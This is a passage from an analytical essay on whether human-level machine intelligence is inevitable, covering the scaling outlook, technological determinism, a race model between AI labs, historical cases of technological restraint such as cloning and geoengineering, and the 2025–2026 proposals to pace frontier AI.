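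Existing models also pose a problem for the proof. Choosing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give the right one 0.001% of the time, while a model with Chinchilla's predicted loss typically assigns the right token a probability of about 14%. Machines have therefore learned at least one broad kind of human behaviour far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that intractability concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so success at one size does not refute it. But then the theorem doesn't rule out success at human scale either, since people and their situations are finite. Human-level machines also only have to do human work, which they can learn partly from rewards rather than from examples of what people did.

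Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-level intelligence is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Someone may still find a sound proof that such learning is infeasible, but none exists yet, and the current argument would need major repairs to become one.

### If scaling fails

The history of AI contains several failures of this kind. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Chalmers describes a long series of optimistic predictions by the pioneers of a method, followed by disappointment and reassessment. Researchers lost interest in neural networks around 1970 and returned to them in the 1980s, but the networks did not dominate the field until after 2012. Each disappointment delayed progress by years or decades, but none was permanent, because people went on to try something else.

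A long delay still matters because it leaves more time for something else to prevent human-level machine intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of human-level machines arriving is 5% a year if scaling keeps working and 0.5% a year if researchers have to find a replacement. The average wait grows from 20 years to 200. If the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.039%, as the experts in the 2022 tournament implied, the chance that human-level machines come first falls from 99% to 93%. The failure of scaling could therefore make their arrival less certain but still very likely.

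Human-level machines would be permanently out of reach only if people could never find a successor to present methods, and it is hard to see what would support that belief. Shortages of text and electricity limit today's methods because they need so much of both. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns a language from fewer words than a large model processes in its first hours of training, so at least one physical system can reach human level without huge amounts of text or electricity.

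## Whether people could decide not to build it

People might be able to build human-level machines and still choose not to. Chalmers counted such a choice among his motivational defeaters, but technological determinists doubt that anyone could make it last. Technological determinism, as used here, is the view that people will sooner or later build whatever they can, however many others object. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is similar but more cautious, since he admits it could be false.

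### The case for determinism

Profit is the most obvious reason to expect someone to build human-level machines. A company that could rent out machine workers would have customers in every industry. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. The figure is a sales pitch, but even 1% of it would be $300 billion.

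Rivalry also gives governments a reason to build it. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would do anything to be first to create superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. The Star reported in 2026 that President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

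Costs are also falling. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps shrinking sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $130,000 in five years, even if chips get no cheaper. More and more groups could then afford to try, and only one has to succeed. Suppose 20 governments and companies are able to build human-level machines, and each has a 99% chance of refraining in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is

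0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

for one year, and only 13% for ten years.

Governments would watch one another when deciding whether to build human-level machine intelligence, so a treaty that restrained one would make it easier for the others to hold back. Karpf writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He agrees that technology tends to go where the money is, but points out that regulation changes where the money is. The determinist case therefore shows that restraint would be difficult, but does not show that it would be impossible.

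### Whether the belief makes itself true

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who consider transformative AI inevitable rely more on a view of history than on technical facts. These people must assume that intelligence does not have to be biological, that the distant past is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Fisher and Severini do not think science can prove any of these assumptions.

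Their best example is a dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks the next technology always takes over, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole is also an S-curve, and that we are near the middle of it. This is hard to settle with data, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. At 5% of its ceiling, an S-curve is only 5% below the exponential curve it started on. Modis has himself underestimated a ceiling, predicting in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72%, when in the United States it is now around 92%.

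This is a good criticism of Kurzweil, who calls the merger of human and machine intelligence our "destiny". It is weaker against Chalmers or Bostrom, whose arguments need progress to continue but not to be exponential. Technical facts also matter more than Fisher and Severini suggest. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of what non-biological systems can do, whatever one thinks about history.

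Fisher and Severini also argue that the belief that AGI is inevitable reinforces itself. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as unable to risk slowing down alone. A simple model shows when belief makes a difference. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or hold back, and the numbers measure how good the result is for the company choosing.

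| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gets one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does, so its beliefs about the other don't affect its choice. Both race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Suppose the companies think that even the winner of a race might lose control of its machines, which lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. If q is the chance that the other company holds back, holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so holding back is better when q is above one-half. The companies will both hold back if they trust each other to do so, and both race if they think the race is unstoppable, even if their technology and aims are the same.

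So Fisher and Severini are right about the second situation but not the first, where only outside enforcement would help. The heads of the leading companies now talk as if they were in the second situation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called technological progress "unstoppable" in 2021 but proposed limits on it in November 2026.

Other critics think the language of inevitability serves the people who use it. Belsunces Gonçalves argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that promises about AGI attract investment, make acceleration seem legitimate, and are hard to check because they concern a distant and vague future. The physicist Anthony Aguirre calls the inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate" in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*. These criticisms do not refute determinism, since a belief can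 be profitable and still be true, but they are a reason not to accept it on the word of someone raising money.

### Technologies that people have resisted

Any valuable technology that people had deliberately left alone would show that they don't always build what they can. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. It has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists human genetic engineering as a plausible but uninvestigated case.

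| Technology | What people gave up | Incentive | Length of restraint | Did anyone break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | A genetic copy of a living or dead person | Weak | Nearly 30 years | No proven case |
| Heritable gene editing | Children free of some inherited diseases | Weak to moderate | About 3 years before the first breach | Yes, in 2018 |
| Geoengineering with particles in the upper atmosphere | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Strong for the world, unclear for any one country | Since 1974 | Only on a tiny scale |
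| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Moderate | Since 1964 in places | Other countries never stopped building |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Strong for the world, unclear for drug companies | Since 1974 | Researchers often get permission |

Reproductive cloning has been possible in principle since scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Dozens of countries ban it in humans, though the United States has no federal law against it. In 2002 a company linked to a religious movement announced that it had produced a cloned baby, but never provided evidence. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, so the biology is probably not the main obstacle. But few people want a clone, and the procedure is dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb to come from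 277 reconstructed eggs.

Restraint on heritable gene editing failed much sooner. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no clinic has openly offered the procedure since. The norm may even have grown stronger, but one scientist with a small team had already broken it, although the incentive to edit embryos was not very strong. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead.

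The cases that AI Impacts studied involve much more money. Spraying particles to reflect sunlight might cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent global warming damage worth a thousand times that. Yet climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. A taboo on research lasted until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold within two years. An American start-up has released more than a hundred balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2022 with the stated aim of cooling the planet, but the amounts are far too small to have a noticeable effect.

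Restraint on nuclear power has varied by country. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build, while France went on building them. Restraint also delayed COVID-19 vaccine trials that deliberately infected participants. Researchers around the world had run at least 60 such trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018, but the first for COVID-19 came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

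These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is possible and valuable. They are weaker evidence that people could resist building human-level machines. AI Impacts' main doubt is about who could have collected the trillions. A country that cooled the planet would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone, whereas a company that built human-level machines could charge for their work. Where one party could collect much of the benefit, as with nuclear power, only some countries held back.

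Restraint can also become easier to sustain because it keeps a technology immature. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as engineers built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970 and engineers had fewer chances to learn. A ban on using advanced AI might slow its progress in a similar way, but companies can improve models in private, and chips would keep improving for other purposes. A violation would also be harder to spot than a half-built reactor, because a data centre training a forbidden model may look like one updating a search engine. Even a large violation can stay hidden, as when the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons.

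### What the proposals of 2025 and 2026 would stop

Many people inside and outside the industry now want to slow AI down, but they disagree about what to stop.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Effect on human-level machines |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence, until it is safe and the public supports it | None intended |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | None by itself |
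| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Risky training runs and the speed of self-improvement | Delay |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | How far superintelligence exceeds people | None intended |
| Aguirre's cap on computation | Training runs above 10²⁷ operations | Possible prevention while the cap works |

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the AI Safety Newsletter described it. It is the only one of these proposals with mass support, but it does not cover a machine that is only as capable as a person.

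The July 2026 letter, signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, is weaker. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for coordination, not to change the pace now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also stresses that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

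In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei described humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", and his later proposals are consistent with that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, let governments block dangerous training runs, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait and has postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Delays of weeks or months hardly affect the chance that human-level machines ever arrive.

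On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But they also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and their limits start above human level and can rise. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

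That is a little unfair, since a limit that rises only after a safety test could hold for a long time. A bigger problem is the suggested measure, perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. OpenAI's o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, so a limit on perplexity would have allowed that whole improvement.

Machines' abilities are so uneven that a limit set above human level might still keep them below it in some kinds of work. If a treaty froze general improvement once models were far enough ahead of people in mathematics, they might not become reliable shopkeepers or electricians. In that case, HLMI would not arrive while the treaty lasted. None of the proposals aims at this result, but a strict limit could produce it.

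Aguirre's proposal comes closest to a ban on human-level machines. He would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations and require government approval for any system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People would stay closely involved in what the permitted systems did, so even very capable combinations of them would not be the "unaided machines" that HLMI requires. But he accepts general systems at about human level, and he wants to keep the option of going further once there are strong guarantees of safety.

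Aguirre's cap already looks too high. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than a tenth of the computation it allows. To offset a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, an agency would have to lower the cap to about 1.3 × 10²³ operations after five years, less than a quarter of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Aguirre provides for lowering the cap, but inspectors would then have to monitor a vast number of ordinary data centres.

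Critics object to these plans for opposing reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still badly inadequate and that by racing it pushes others to race. The US government's approach is less strict than any of the plans. In September six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Basu (2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

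Governments can act more forcefully when they want to. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. But these models had already been built, and Anthropic later restored access.

### Delaying and preventing

A temporary ban could delay human-level machines, but preventing them would require a ban that lasts as long as anyone is able to build them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30% chance of derailing transformative AGI before 2043, but even if that happened, it could still arrive in 2060. If a worldwide ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

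Breaking the ban would not always produce a human-level machine. He Jiankui needed only a small laboratory to edit human embryos, whereas a secret AI project might need a large data centre for months, and inspectors could find it in time. Suppose someone breaks the ban in 5% of years, and one attempt in ten succeeds before anyone stops it. The yearly chance of arrival is then 0.5%, which gives the ban a 61% chance of preventing such a machine for a century, but only a 0.7% chance of preventing one for 1,000 years.

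A ban has a good chance of lasting forever only if the risk of a lapse keeps shrinking. If the risk starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 2% a year, there is a 61% chance that the ban never lapses. The risk could shrink this way if refusing to build such machines became a settled moral norm that each generation taught the next, or if a permanent world authority controlled every large computer. Falling costs would push the risk up, because each year more people could afford to break the ban.
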